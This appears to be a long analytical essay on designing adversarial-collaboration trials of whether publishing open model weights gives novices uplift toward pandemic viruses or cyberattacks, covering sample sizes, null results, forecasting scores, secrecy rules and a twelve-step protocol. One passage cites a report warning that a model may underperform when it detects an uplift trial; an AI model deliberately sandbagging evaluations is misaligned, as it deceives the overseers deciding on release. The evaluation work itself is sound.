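Cybersecurity tasks can be very quick. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a contest on a university campus in which participants had 24 hours to solve new puzzles with an AI assistant. The researchers logged every exchange and also had AI agents try the same puzzles without human help. A trial of open weights should also test agents alone, because if they do better than people working with the model, measuring only what those people achieve will understate the danger.

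However, a safeguarded model is unlikely to refuse to help with a harmless virus, so it would help the closed group about as much as a model without safeguards. The trial would then understate what an attacker gains by switching to open weights. The developer could prevent this by setting the closed model's filters to treat the substitute task as if it were the dangerous one. If that isn't possible, researchers could measure separately how often the model refuses truly dangerous requests, including disguised ones, and adjust the results. The problem is smaller in cybersecurity, because an attack on a practice network looks much like an attack on a real one.

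### How many people the trial needs

The number depends on how large a difference the organisers want to be able to detect. If p₁ is the success rate in one condition and p₂ the rate in the other, each condition needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level in a two-sided test, which means that a model with no effect would produce a "significant" difference in 5% of trials. The 0.84 comes from a power of 80%, meaning that the trial will detect a real difference of this size four times in five. For a rise from 5% to 25%, this gives

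n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.1875) / 0.20² ≈ 46

| Rise in success | People per condition | All four conditions | Rough cost in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 25% | 46 | 184 | $2.3 million |
| 6% to 12% | 353 | 1,412 | $17.5 million |
| 20% to 25% | 1,091 | 4,364 | $54 million |

These very rough cost estimates use the price per participant from Active Site's trial, about $12,400. A larger trial might cost less per head or need a second building. The formula also slightly underestimates how many people are needed when groups are small. With 46 people and a 5% success rate, one expects only two or three successes, and an exact test would need nearly 60 people per condition.

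The release decision mainly depends on the comparison in the bottom row, between the candidate and the best existing open model, but their success rates will often be close. If 20% of people reach the goal with the older model and 25% with the candidate, the trial needs more than a thousand people in each of those two groups. A small trial could be enough to compare the candidate with web search, because those success rates may be very different. The organisers could therefore save money by making the web and closed groups much smaller.

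Few trials have come near these numbers. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, which would be about 27 per condition here. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, including two in real laboratories that had 8 and 10 participants.

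The parties would also have to agree on the significance level. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends 0.5% instead of 5% for new causal claims, which would raise the first two rows of the table to 78 and 599 people per condition. A stricter level reduces false alarms, but unless the organisers recruit the extra people, the test is more likely to miss a real effect, which someone who worries about irreversible releases will consider the worse mistake. The openness side may well prefer 0.5% and the cautious side 5%, so they should agree on the level before they know which side it would help.

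*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on a pilot, argues that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for uplift studies and that researchers should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. Its reason is that regulators do not currently face a "go/no-go" decision that needs a single answer. But a developer deciding whether to publish weights does face one, and description alone would let each camp emphasise the parts it liked. Still, description is the most that a handful of team exercises can provide, and it can explain results that the numbers alone don't explain, as the transcripts from Active Site's trial did.

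### What a null result would mean

Suppose the organisers run the small version, with 46 people per condition, and find no significant difference. The test had an 80% chance of detecting an increase in success from 5% to 25%, so the result is good evidence that the model doesn't have an effect that large. But the test had only about a 17% chance of detecting an increase from 6% to 12%, so the model could still plausibly double the success rate.

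A null result has a 95% probability if the model has no effect and about 83% if it doubles success, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.83 ≈ 1.14 in favor of no effect. Someone who thought these were the only two possibilities, and equally likely, should now be 47% sure of a doubling. With 353 people per condition, the ratio would be 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75, and the same person should be about 17% sure.

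"No significant difference" is a poor criterion for declaring a release safe, because the easiest way to meet it is to recruit too few people. It would be better to agree on the largest rise that both sides would call small, and then check whether the trial rules out anything larger. If 5% succeed in both conditions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 9 percentage points either side of zero with 46 people per condition, and about 3 points with 353. The larger trial can therefore exclude a rise from 5% to anything much above 8%, while a rise to 13% would still be possible in the smaller one.

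Beam's developer ran into this problem when it tested whether Beam would help novices more than Kimi K3, which anyone could already download. This is the right comparison for a release decision. Ten people used each model for five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but an outlier had a large effect on the averages. Eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the Beam users scored zero.

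*Beam Model Technical Report* openly acknowledges the uncertainty but concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial can't support this conclusion because it had no group without AI, so it could not measure uplift from either model. Also, with ten people per group, even a rise in the success rate from 5% to 25% would reach statistical significance in only about one trial in twenty.

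A large trial with a null result would still cover only the tasks and people in it. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that researchers have to narrow a misuse scenario to a single pathway to study it, and that finding no uplift there does not rule out uplift on other pathways. The cautious side could therefore always name another pathway. Before the trial, both camps should list the pathways they consider most likely and agree that a result on the top two or three counts as some evidence, so that the dispute does not continue indefinitely.

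### Cost and speed

Laboratory trials last long enough for the AI models being tested to change. In Active Site's trial, participants with AI access got GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so Hong and colleagues measured the effect of a changing set of models. While one of the interviewees was planning a cybersecurity study, a model began to refuse more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available.

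A downloaded model stays the same until someone changes it, so only the group using a closed model depends on a company's promise to keep its model fixed.

Even so, the improvement that Rodriguez and colleagues found in 2026 models suggests that the results will become outdated. Rerunning only the candidate group with each new model would cost less than a full trial, but people get better at using AI, so a group recruited in 2027 would not be comparable with a web group from 2026.

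Slow trials may be most useful for calibrating faster tests. Murray and colleagues prefer to base their estimates on automated tests because uplift studies are expensive and soon out of date. But they have to ask experts how a test score translates into an attacker's chance of success. If several trials measured what people achieved with models that had different scores, that translation would rest partly on data. A developer could then test a new model in days and use its score to estimate roughly what people would achieve with it, provided the relationship still held for new models.

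For a single release, it would make sense to begin with cybersecurity, where a trial can take only days. It would also make sense to start the laboratory work before the candidate model is finished, using a closed model of similar ability with its filters off.

### From the trial to real attacks, and from one field to another

Unlike a volunteer in a trial, a real attacker has to avoid arrest, but may have years to spend and can choose whichever route looks easiest. The trial's success rates are therefore a poor guide to real attacks. The ratio between the two groups' rates may be a better guide, since both groups faced the same artificial task, but this is an assumption, and it fails if the model helps mostly with steps that the trial leaves out.

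*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that a model may also underperform if it detects that it is in an uplift trial. The organisers can look for signs of this in the transcripts and, for open-weight models, in the model's internal workings, but neither method is certain to catch it.

Results carry over poorly between biology and cybersecurity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that success in cyberattack tests has risen fairly predictably with the capability of the model, while uplift in biology is uneven and depends on the stage of the work. A cyberattack also takes place entirely on computers, so a model can carry out most of the steps itself. A reassuring laboratory trial is therefore not good evidence that a model skilled at hacking is safe, nor is an alarming hacking test good evidence about epidemics.

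Even among computer-based biology tasks, the result can depend on which task is chosen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, AI greatly improved novices' overall accuracy, but on one test, which asked for long answers about virology, novices with AI scored 0.53 and those without it scored 0.58. If the two camps had used only that test, they would have concluded that AI didn't help.

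## Choosing the participants, the rules and the scoring

Neither camp will trust the choice of which tests count if the other camp makes it alone. The exercise therefore needs participants who really hold each position and organizers whom both camps trust.

### Who should take part

Four or five people from each side are probably enough. They should publish their forecasts under their own names, so that they can't easily disown them. Nathan Lambert is an obvious candidate for the openness side, since he has asked in public what would change his mind. The cautious side could include the people who wrote Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3, because they have made claims that a trial could test. Elizabeth Seger would make a better arbiter than adversary, because she has argued for open models and also co-written a paper on how hard their risks are to manage.

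In a survey by Isch and colleagues, participants in past collaborations advised choosing adversaries carefully and looking for respect and intellectual humility. Of the 29 people surveyed, 27 would collaborate again, but nine of those were hesitant and would do so only in particular circumstances. Agreeable opponents make a project more pleasant, but they tend to be moderates, and the rest of their camps may ignore any agreement they reach.

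The leading figures may also refuse to take part. Isch and colleagues suspect that scholars are especially reluctant when they doubt their own theory would survive a test, and suggest recruiting their more peripheral collaborators instead. A stand-in is useful only if the leading figure accepts them. Before the test, each stand-in should therefore send that figure the written cruxes and ask whether the cruxes are correct. The organisers should publish the reply or state that there was none.

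The organisers can also check directly whether the participants are more moderate than the rest of their camp, by asking roughly 30 non-participants from each camp to make the same forecasts. If the median probability of a large uplift is 60% among cautious non-participants and 35% among cautious participants, the organisers have recruited moderates. Repeating the survey after the collaboration would show whether the result persuaded people who didn't take part.

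| Role | Task | May they have a stake? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries from both sides | Agree on the tests and forecast the results | Yes, if they disclose it |
| Virologists, penetration testers and incident responders | Check that the tasks include the hard parts of real attacks | Yes, if they disclose it |
| About 30 superforecasters | Forecast the results and the harm independently | No |
| Arbiter | Keep the records, rule on disputes and control the data | No |
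| Independent test team | Run the trial and analyse it | No |

The exercise needs both specialists and generalists. In their 2022 work on existential risk, Karger and colleagues expected superforecasters to be better at predicting events and specialists to be better at identifying which early signs are worth predicting. Later results also support including both, because the virologists greatly overestimated how well beginners would do in the laboratory, and the superforecasters underestimated progress in AI.

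The test team would ideally work at two sites. INTREPID, the consciousness project that compares three theories, does this in Glasgow and Toronto. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* requires the teams at both sites and the leaders of all three theories to agree to any change in the plan, and the project to record the reason publicly.

### Who pays

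Adversaries are supposed to take a side, so an employee of Anthropic or Nvidia can be one. The arbiter, the testers and the superforecasters should have no shares in an AI developer or chipmaker and no recent income from one.

Neutral funding is harder to find. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the 2023 exercise on AI catastrophe and has supported much of the research on forecasting methods. It is known for its concern about AI risk, so supporters of open weights could reasonably object if it were the only funder, as could the cautious side if Nvidia were. Each camp could raise half the money, or a foundation with no position on the dispute could pay, as Templeton did for the consciousness projects.

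The arbiter should receive all the funding before the trial begins, because a funder who can withhold payments can block an unwelcome result. A developer that supplies an unreleased model has similar power, so it should give up any right to block publication of anything except dangerous details.

### Agreeing on what a result would mean

Under Kahneman's rules, each side should say beforehand how it would interpret unwelcome results. One participant told Isch and colleagues that such agreements work "almost as a contract". When the dispute is about probabilities, these agreements can include numbers.

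Suppose the disputed claim is that the new model gives novices a large uplift, which the parties define as at least doubling their success rate compared with the best older open model. The cautious expert puts the probability of this at 80%, and her opponent puts it at 10%. They agree that a rise of less than two percentage points in the success rate is eight times as likely if the uplift is small as if it is large. The trial then finds a rise of that size.

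| | Cautious expert | Openness expert | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 80% | 10% | 70 |
| Afterwards, if both use a ratio of 8 | 33% | 1.4% | 32 |
| Afterwards, if she uses 1.5 and he uses 8 | 73% | 1.4% | 71 |

With the agreed ratio, her odds fall from 4:1 to 1:2, and his fall from 1:9 to 1:72. She still thinks a large uplift is 24 times as likely as he does, but both now think it unlikely, which may be all a developer needs to know.

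The last row shows what happens if she thinks the participants were too poorly motivated for the result to mean much. Each expert has updated correctly given their own assumptions, but the gap between them is slightly wider than before the trial.

The parties should therefore write down the two probabilities behind the ratio. He might say that the result has an 80% chance if the uplift is small and a 10% chance if it is large, while she says 60% and 40%. By her figures, the opposite result is only 1.5 times as likely if the uplift is large as if it is small. It would raise her probability that the uplift is large from 80% to 86%, so she couldn't then present it as decisive.

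She could treat a reassuring result as weak evidence and an alarming one as strong without contradicting herself. If she gives the reassuring result a 98% chance when the uplift is small and 65% when it is large, the likelihood ratios are 1.5 for a reassuring result and 17.5 for an alarming one. But then she must put the overall chance of a reassuring result at 72%, despite being 80% sure that the uplift is large. If she is unwilling to say that in public, her figures are probably wrong.

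When the ratios differ this much, the best response is to improve the test, for instance by paying participants a bonus for success. If the experts still disagree, the arbiter should publish both ratios and let readers choose between them.

### Adding up several tests

Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023), in *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration*, argue that adversarial collaboration has not spread far in neuroscience because people are too concerned with refuting theories. They propose that opponents instead score each theory by how well it predicted the data, and accumulate the evidence over many studies, none of which has to be decisive.

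For a trial of open weights, each side would divide 100% among the possible results beforehand. These forecasts are invented:

| Rise in success rate | Cautious side | Openness side | Likelihood ratio if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 points | 20% | 75% | 3.8 for the openness side |
| 5 to 15 points | 30% | 20% | 1.5 for the cautious side |
| Over 15 points | 50% | 5% | 10 for the cautious side |

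Ratios from further tests can be multiplied, provided that each side takes the earlier results into account when forecasting each new test. A side gains less from a vague prediction than from a specific one that turns out to be right. If the cautious side had given the three possible results equal probabilities, a rise of over 15 points would favour it by about 6.7 to one instead of 10 to one.

INTREPID plans to use this method, but each theory's supporters registered only the direction of the effect they expected and their confidence in it, not its size. One theory predicts, with high confidence, either no change or a modest decrease. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* acknowledges that this may make it hard to decide between the theories. The two camps on open weights should give numerical predictions from the start. They should also be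 free to make no prediction. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* warns that insisting on tests for which everyone has a prediction can lead to tests of peripheral claims.

The scores only compare the two sides. If one side gave the actual result a 2% probability and the other gave it 1%, the first wins by two to one even though both were badly wrong. The arbiter should therefore publish the probabilities as well as the ratio.

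### Why keeping score of disasters won't work

It might seem simpler to wait and see whose forecast of real harm is right. In the 2025 biosecurity survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match top virologists. Suppose one expert now holds each figure. A year without an epidemic has a probability of 99.7% on the lower forecast and 98.5% on the higher one, so it favours the lower one by a ratio of only 1.012. The number of quiet years needed for a ratio of ten to one is

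n = ln 10 / ln(0.997 / 0.985) ≈ 190

Ten years without an epidemic would favour the lower forecast by 1.13 to one. An epidemic would favour the higher forecast by five to one, but even under that forecast the chance of one in a decade is only 14%. If one occurred, investigators would still have to establish that people caused it and that an open-weight model helped them.

### Rewarding honest forecasts

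A *proper scoring rule* gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. One example is the Brier score, 2 × (1 − f)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance expects a score of 0.42 if she says so, and 0.50 if she says 10% or 50%.

The Brier score barely distinguishes between forecasts of rare events. The logarithmic score, ln f, does better, and higher (less negative) scores are better.

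| | Forecast of 0.3% | Forecast of 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the event happens | 1.988 | 1.940 |
| Logarithmic score if it happens | −5.8 | −4.2 |
| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.00002 | 0.00045 |
| Logarithmic score if it doesn't | −0.003 | −0.015 |

Karger and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for existential risks partly for this reason. It is harsh, because someone who declares an event impossible and is wrong scores minus infinity and can never recover. It also doesn't make the evidence arrive sooner. And no scoring rule works as intended if only the top forecaster wins a prize, because gambling on an unlikely outcome may then be more profitable than forecasting honestly.

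Karger and colleagues think forecasters should report unbiased probabilities, and policymakers should then decide which mistake would be worse. They therefore oppose penalising underestimates of risk more than overestimates, which some people on the cautious side may want because underestimates could lead to more deaths. They are surely right here, because the openness side would have no reason to trust forecasts that people were paid to inflate.

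Everyone should also answer the same questions in the same period. Critics of earlier tournaments argued that some forecasters looked accurate because they chose easy questions or waited until the answer was nearly known. Mellers replies that choosing questions well and knowing when to forecast are part of the skill, but her proposed collaboration with those critics would hold both constant.

### Asking about nearer events

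Disasters are too rare to score, so forecasters can be scored on a chain of earlier events that might lead to one. After a model's release, these might include criminals selling a modified version within six months, investigators recovering the model from an attacker's computer within a year, and insurers' losses from ransomware rising by 25% within two years. Karger and colleagues want such signs to correlate strongly with the eventual outcome but weakly with one another, so that each adds new information.

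The weakness of this approach is that nobody can check how much a rise in ransomware should change an expert's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. Two experts could agree on every nearer question and still disagree about how much to change that estimate.

The wording of conditional questions can also produce a misleading answer. If forecasters give the chance of a major attack if the developer publishes the weights and the chance if it doesn't, the difference between the two may not be the effect of publishing. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) shows why, using face masks as an example. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster may expect more deaths with a mask mandate than without one, even if she is sure that masks save lives.

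Similarly, developers are more likely to publish models that look safe. In a hypothetical example, a new model is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous, and the developer publishes 90% of the harmless models and 10% of the dangerous ones.

| Chance of a major attack | Harmless model | Dangerous model | Ordinary conditional forecast | Forecast if the decision ignores safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
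| Weights published | 1.2% | 8% | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| Weights withheld | 1% | 5% | 4.6% | 3% |

Publishing raises the risk for both kinds of model, yet the ordinary forecasts make it appear to cut the risk by more than half. Karger and colleagues solve this by asking forecasters to assume someone carries out the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. The question about open weights should therefore begin, "Suppose the developer publishes this model's weights tomorrow, whatever its tests have shown".

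### Predicting other people's forecasts

Nobody can observe both what happens after a model is released and what would have happened without the release, so forecasts of the release's effect can't be checked directly. *Reciprocal scoring* is a way to reward careful forecasts in such cases. The organisers divide forecasters with good records into two groups and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If forecasters expect the other group to try hard to find the truth, their best strategy is to do the same.

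Karger and colleagues tested a version of this on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, about a month ahead. One group could win a prize for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third through a lottery that ignored their answers. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the lottery group. On another measure, which included how uncertain people said they were, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy. The researchers could check the answers to all ten questions, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about questions whose answers can't be checked.

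Karger and colleagues discuss four weaknesses of this scoring method. Forecasters may copy a bias they expect in the other group, put in little effort and settle on an obvious number, or arrange their answers with a friend on the other side. Keeping the groups anonymous and requiring forecasters to explain their reasoning help with the last two problems. Forecasters may also ignore information that they think the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues suggest using large groups to address this. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works if the fact is in an obscure article, but not if it is in a classified report or a company's unpublished test, and some of the best evidence on biological risk is in sources like these.

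Both groups should consist of superforecasters, divided at random. If the cautious camp formed one group and the openness camp the other, each would earn money by guessing what its opponents think. The two camps can still predict each other's medians as a separate exercise, which is a good test of whether they understand each other.

### Results too dangerous to publish

A trial that shows exactly where a model helps people make a virus would also help someone who wants to make one. Even the questions can be dangerous. Karger and colleagues say it would be reckless to hold a contest to predict which pathogens could most efficiently be edited to cause the most harm. They reject both unrestricted inquiry and a veto on any research that someone could plausibly misuse. They would slow down only when leading scientists raise the alarm, as they say is now happening with engineered pandemics. The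 two camps are likely to disagree about when to restrict research too, so they need to agree on a publication rule before the trial produces any dangerous findings.

| Material | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| The design, the forecasts and the success rates in each condition | Everyone |
| Unknown flaws in real software that turn up in the trial | The software's maker, then everyone after a fix is available |
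| Biology transcripts and the steps with which the model helped most | The arbiter, the test team and one vetted reader from each side |
| Methods used to make the model more dangerous | The test team and the developer |

Outsiders then have to trust a result that they can only partly check. The best safeguard is to have each vetted reader sign a statement saying whether the public summary is fair. If a critic and a supporter of open weights both say it is fair, the summary is much more credible than one from a company that tested its own model. The arbiter can also publish a cryptographic hash of the full plan and, later, of the data. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. It can prove that nobody rewrote the plan after seeing the results, but not that the data were genuine.

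Secrecy would still limit later analysis. Researchers had to go back to transcripts and notebooks to discover how much the beginners in Active Site's trial had been held back by bad advice. The test team could allow some work of this kind by running other researchers' analyses on the restricted data and releasing only the totals.

Publishing the main result can also be dangerous. If a model that is already public is found to help beginners greatly, criminals will learn which one to download. The organisers may want to delay publication so that defenders can prepare, but the parties should agree on a maximum delay in advance. Otherwise, one of them could use the danger as an excuse to suppress the result.

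### Using language models to find cruxes

Finding good cruxes took the 2023 participants many hours. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could do it, using eight models and 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, a model read up to ten news articles and proposed a smaller question whose answer would be known within a certain 30-day window. The researchers then measured how far the market's probability moved when the answer came.

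In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026), the best models scored 0.016 bits, narrowly beating the 0.007 bits of a baseline that picked moments at random. A market that moved from 50% to about 57% would score 0.016, and one that moved to 55% would score 0.007. However, Dai and colleagues also found that scores correlated strongly with general ability (0.90), and developers have released much stronger models since. There is also no busy market on the marginal risk of open weights, so a crux about it couldn't be checked this way.

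Reber and colleagues asked whether models can tell in advance what their own forecasts will depend on. They had models forecast the same event many times, and compared the forecasts in pairs to find the factual questions on which they differed. They also asked a model to name these questions beforehand. They then pooled the two lists, grouped similar questions, and measured what share of the groups contained questions from both lists. For 59 basketball games, 13% of the groups did, compared with 39% expected if the questions were shuffled between the lists at random. For 15 events on the forecasting site Metaculus, the share was 40%, compared with 71% expected from shuffling. The models that named the questions beforehand were mostly small, and on Metaculus they hadn't seen the web pages behind the forecasts, so stronger and better-informed models might do better.

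This suggests that models would be more useful for comparing arguments than for naming the cruxes of the open-weights dispute themselves. The organisers could have each adversary write out a full argument, then have a model compare the arguments in pairs and list the facts on which they conflict. This could also help the adversaries, since people have trouble naming their own cruxes, as the 2023 forecasters did. Nobody has yet tested whether cruxes found this way help people, so the adversaries should treat the list as suggestions and choose from it themselves.

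Models might also rehearse the debate, but copies of one model probably won't help. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, let groups of three models read one another's forecasts on 202 questions. Forecasts improved by about 4% when the models were different, but not when they were identical. The evidence is thin, since only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant (p = 0.017), and it would not have survived a standard correction for multiple tests. Using several models also makes sense because the companies that make them have a stake in the dispute, so at least one should be closed and one open-weight.

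### A protocol

1. **Fix the question.** Name one model and a date, and ask how much harm publishing its weights tomorrow would add by then.
2. **Recruit.** Find four or five named adversaries for each side, the specialists, about 30 superforecasters, an arbiter and a test team. Survey 30 other people from each camp.
3. **Secure the money and the model.** Give the arbiter the full budget, publish everyone's interests, and have the developer give up its veto.
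4. **Choose the cruxes.** Compare the adversaries' written arguments and pick no more than three factual questions that a test could answer.
5. **Design the trial.** Agree on the four conditions, the tasks, the number of participants, the significance level and the smallest rise in success that both sides would call important.
6. **Record the forecasts.** Each adversary privately gives a probability for a large uplift, the chance of each result if the uplift is large and if it is small, and a forecast of harm after each result. The arbiter sends back answers that contradict one another.
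7. **Agree on secrecy.** Decide who may read what and the longest permitted delay. Publish the plan, the forecasts and the hash.
8. **Run the tests.** Start with cybersecurity. If the model isn't ready for the laboratory, begin there with a closed model of similar ability and its filters off.
9. **Analyse blind.** The analysts should not know which condition is which. Any change to the plan needs both sides' consent and a public explanation.
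10. **Update separately.** Within a week of the result, each adversary gives new forecasts before seeing anyone else's. The arbiter publishes them beside the changes that each person had promised.
11. **Allow one more round.** Each side may ask for one further test, with new forecasts, to be finished within two months.
12. **Publish on a fixed date.** Write one account of the results and a separate discussion from each side, whether or not they agree. Score the nearer questions after six months, one year and two years.
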